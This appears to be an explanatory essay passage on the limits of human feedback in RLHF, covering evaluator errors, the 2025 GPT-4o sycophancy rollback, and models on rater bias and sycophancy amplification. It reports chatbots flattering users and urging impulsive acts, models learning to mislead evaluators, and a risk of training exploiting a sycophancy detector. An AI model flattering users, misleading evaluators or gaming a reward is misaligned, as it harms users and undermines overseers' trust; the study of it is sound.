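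Xing examined real response times from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. The experimenters knew how much closer one bar was to the target angle. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A single response time contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single choice.

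However, everyone in that experiment could see the bars. If an annotator searches for a flaw and doesn't find it, evidence builds up as slowly as it would for two equally good answers, so the choices and response times look the same in both cases. Response times can therefore reveal that an annotator rushed, but not a difference that careful annotators still miss.

Evaluators do sometimes miss the relevant difference. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators judged answers a language model gave before and after RLHF. On questions about a text, they used the full three minutes for both sets of answers, yet over 70% of them made more mistakes on the answers written after RLHF. On programming tasks, 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, despite putting in at least as much effort.

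### More time, evidence and AI help

Extra time is not always enough either. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in summaries even with unlimited time. Tools can help, as they did for people checking labels for Skywork-Reward-V2.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which people fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote over an average of 5.5 judgments per sentence raised this to 80.6%. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority of five people would have been right about 90% of the time. But people often made mistakes on the same sentences, so adding many more votes would probably have helped little.

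An AI fact-checker with a search engine was 87.7% accurate. Jain and colleagues then used human votes only for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When people saw the AI's verdict and confidence instead, they relied on the AI too much. The benefit of the evidence also disappeared as people improved with practice.

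A larger study had less success with AI assistance. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans or deception by an AI system. In one form of assistance, people saw up to three possible answers from an AI model in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, the model split the task into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often the majority of three people was right.

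| Assistance | All questions | Questions the AI model got wrong, without assistance | Questions the AI model got wrong, with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Without assistance, people got 62.5% of all questions right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. But people with assistance corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without assistance, 81.2% with the first method and 84.9% with the second. The study did not establish that the assistance caused these differences, but the details suggest how it might have. When the AI's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people rarely chose the right one, even though they didn't know which answer was the AI's top one. With the second method, the AI often left nothing for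 people to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

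## Sycophancy and biases that evaluators share

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call such flattery and undue agreement sycophancy. A shortage of feedback can't explain it, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

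### What changed in training

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for things such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. These included better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

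OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the ratings have weight $w$, training favors flattery when $0.5w > 0.4$, or $w > 0.8$. Collecting ten times as many ratings would give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 but would not show what $w$ should be.

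The update did well before release on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that these users preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the A/B tests measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whether people liked the answers, so they were poorly suited to catching flattery. No release test measured sycophancy directly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users liked it.

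It is less clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later wrote more cautiously that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes a comparison with an otherwise identical version of the update trained without the ratings.

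Evidence also points to other causes. The version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, though it dated from late March, before the April update added its new signal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that an OpenAI model designer also blamed a system message, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. The evidence therefore supports the claim that overweighting users' approval made the problem worse, but not the claim that thumbs ratings alone caused it.

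Afterward, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to expert testers' impressions.

### Errors that averaging removes

Suppose each rater's score for an answer is its true quality plus a bias $b$ that all raters share, plus an independent error with variance $s^2$. The average of $n$ scores then has a mean squared error of

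$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

More raters shrink only the second term.

The same happens with comparisons. Suppose every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, values a correct answer at 1 and adds a bonus of 1.5 to any answer that agrees with the user. When the user is wrong, the agreeing answer gets 1.5 and the correct one gets 1, so raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). The standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.2 with a hundred labels and 0.002 with a million, so more labels only make the estimate of the wrong preference more precise. Majority voting strengthens the bias, since a majority of 101 raters would choose the agreeing answer more than 99% of the time.

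Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish a shared bias from correlated errors. They ask what would happen if stressful working conditions changed raters' preferences. If a fifth of labels came from such conditions, and the conditions made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, raters would choose that kind of answer 3 points more often overall, even if their errors were independent.

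Correlation has a different effect, which is to reduce the number of independent judgments. With $N$ raters in groups of $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

In one of their illustrations, 1,000 raters work in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within each group, and are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. By the same formula, hiring ten times as many people would raise the effective number to about 50 if they joined the same five groups, or to about 480 if they formed new groups of 200. Recruiting from more groups therefore helps with biases specific to each group, but not with a bias that every group shares.

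Correlation also makes a shared bias harder to detect. With 48 effective judgments, a choice rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 3-point shift is too small to distinguish from chance. A reward model trained on the labels would still learn the shift, and optimization could then enlarge it. Moving a choice rate from 50% to 53% raises the fitted reward difference by 0.12. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, that increase multiplies the odds of the favored answer by about 11.

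Nobody has measured these quantities among RLHF raters. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes lasting strain comes from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis to test.

### Sycophancy with unlimited data

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, assume that the reward model has learned from infinitely many comparisons and that training finds the best policy for that reward. Under these assumptions, any sycophancy that remains can't be due to a shortage of labels.

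They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees with it before preference training. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\tau$ the penalty weight, and then rescales. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its other answers. The new probability of agreement is

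$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

and subtracting $p$ gives

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the model already corrects the user nearly every time, the change is small unless the reward for agreeing is far higher than the reward for correcting.

When optimization is weak, $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1 + r/\tau$, so sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Strong optimization depends more on the highest rewards and can reduce sycophancy even in that case. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with $\tau = 1$ raises this to 70%, but training with $\tau = 0.25$ lowers it to 3%, because the few corrections with a reward of 3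 then receive most of the probability.

If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward difference between two answers equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. The difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers is therefore the average log-odds over all pairs that contain one of each. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the comparisons. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers have log-odds of 1 against any correction, and the other 20% are so fawning that their log-odds are −5. Agreeing answers then win 59% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.2, so weak optimization reduces sycophancy. If people don't follow the model exactly, a large enough average still guarantees a higher average reward for agreement.

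Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average reward.

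A reward model then picked the best of N answers from another language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on the others. The measured gap therefore predicts how optimization affects a different model's answers, but this result doesn't show where the gap came from.

Part of the preference for agreeing answers may come from style. The instruction to support the user also told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, which may have made those answers sound more confident. The reward models learned from finite datasets, so the measurements don't test the assumption of unlimited data. The Chatbot Arena choices that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied are separate evidence that people like agreement, though the user may often have been right in those conversations.

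Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to see a correction as the mistake. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an especially risky signal, since they come from the person whose belief is in question.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. This multiplies the weight of those answers by $e^{-\lambda/\tau}$. To keep agreement at its original level, $m_1 e^{-\lambda/\tau}$ must equal $m_0$, which gives

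$$\lambda = \tau \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and no penalty otherwise. In the example with $\tau = 1$, the penalty is about 0.83 and agreement returns to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that do not increase sycophancy, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. But it only prevents training from adding sycophancy, and leaves whatever the model had before.

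### Feedback that is wrong in some contexts

People may judge most answers well and go wrong only on certain prompts. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies this case with two possible reward functions that differ only on a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts, which arrive at random. On those prompts, the labels depart from an even split by $\varepsilon$. On all others they are coin flips. Let $\gamma$ be the loss from following the wrong one of the two rewards. The theorem states that after $n$ queries, any method has an expected loss, under at least one of the rewards, of at least

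$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

The proof bounds how much information, measured by KL divergence, $n$ labels provide for telling the two rewards apart. A label on an affected prompt provides at most $\kappa$, and only a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts provide any, so the total is at most $n\alpha\kappa$. A standard inequality then gives a minimum probability of picking the wrong reward.

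The lower bound on the loss falls quickly as $n$ grows. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is $0.11\gamma$ after 1,000 queries and $0.00008\gamma$ after 10,000. The theorem does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that learning takes "exponentially many samples". The bound falls exponentially with $n$, and the number of queries it requires grows only in proportion to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$.

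Gaikwad then adds an oracle that flags the affected prompts. The method collects labels only on flagged prompts and follows the majority. This needs

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

prompts on average to bring the loss down to $\eta$, which depends on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the lower bound. The oracle therefore doesn't overcome an exponential barrier, but it does save labels. To reduce the loss to 1% of $\gamma$ with the same $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, the method has to screen about 23,000 prompts but needs labels on only about 230 of them.

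The paper's definition of the bias has a more serious problem. On the affected prompts, people favor the truly better answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ under one reward and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ under the other. Suppose these prompts contain a false belief and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If agreeing is truly better, people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. They also choose it 60% of the time if correcting is truly better, because they then favor the correction only 40% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so no number of them can show which reward is right.

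The proofs treat each label as if it showed whether the person had picked the truly better answer, but the program could only determine that if it already had the right reward. Under the paper's definition, the loss therefore never shrinks with more data, and flagging the affected prompts is not enough to fix it.

A flag would still be valuable if someone could check the flagged prompts by a more reliable method, because it would show where a few reliable judgments are needed. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the same reward applies to all the flagged prompts. Five checks would then identify the right reward with 99% probability. Without the flag, the expert would have to look through about 500 prompts to find five where the feedback is biased.

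Neither version of the argument supports the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". More data closes the gap if the labels are only noisy, as the proofs assume. If the labels are biased in the paper's sense, more of them can't close it, but a few reliable checks can.

### Penalties, rules, audits and trusted checks

For the raters who value correctness at 1 and agreement at 1.5, a penalty can help or go wrong. The table gives the agreeing answer's reward minus the disagreeing answer's reward.

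| | No penalty | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| User is wrong | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |

With a penalty of 1.5 on every agreeing answer, the correct answer earns the higher reward in both cases. A penalty of 3 trains the chatbot to contradict people who are right. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by penalizing agreement only with false beliefs, but that requires identifying which beliefs are false. It also requires detecting agreement, which a chatbot can express through emphasis or omission. The researchers warn that training may lead the chatbot to exploit the detector's mistakes.

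OpenAI later used a similar approach, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are large improvements, but the training and the tests may share a definition of sycophancy. If so, the tests would miss whatever that definition leaves out.

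Questions with known answers can help set the size of a penalty. In the example, 200 labels on prompts where the user is right and 200 where the user is wrong would be enough to estimate the bonus for agreement as 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.15. The estimate applies to other prompts only if people reward agreement equally everywhere. They may value agreement more when they ask for advice on a divorce than when they ask a trivia question, and requests for advice rarely have known answers.

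Developers can add written rules stating that agreement is not good in itself. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for supervision by explicit rules or by AI models, which could avoid inheriting raters' biases. But OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy before the April update, and the company had no release test to enforce them. An AI judge that applies such rules may also have learned from human data to favor agreement.

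A rule also depends on a judgment about what counts as a bias. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October 2025, OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. The raters' choices show how much they like agreement, but not whether a chatbot should provide it. Somebody has to decide that by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

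Audits of labeling conditions look for the source of a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, and that chatbots trained on their labels are most validating when users are in distress. Only companies with records of individual raters can test the first prediction. Outsiders can test the second, but a positive result could also mean that the company made its chatbot comforting on purpose. Randomly assigning the same pairs of responses to raters early and late in their shifts would give clearer evidence that conditions affect the labels. This experiment would not show which labels are right, and it would miss a bias that raters have all day.

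The much larger volume of ordinary feedback can outweigh trusted checks on a small sample, so those checks need protection. OpenAI's expert testers provided such a check in April 2025, but the company let the A/B results override it. Similarly, a few hundred expert labels would have little influence if they were simply added to millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Driss and colleagues instead used their trusted examples to decide how much weight to give each ordinary label. This method still depends on the trusted experts noticing the flaw and naming it clearly. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was already discussing sycophancy before the release.
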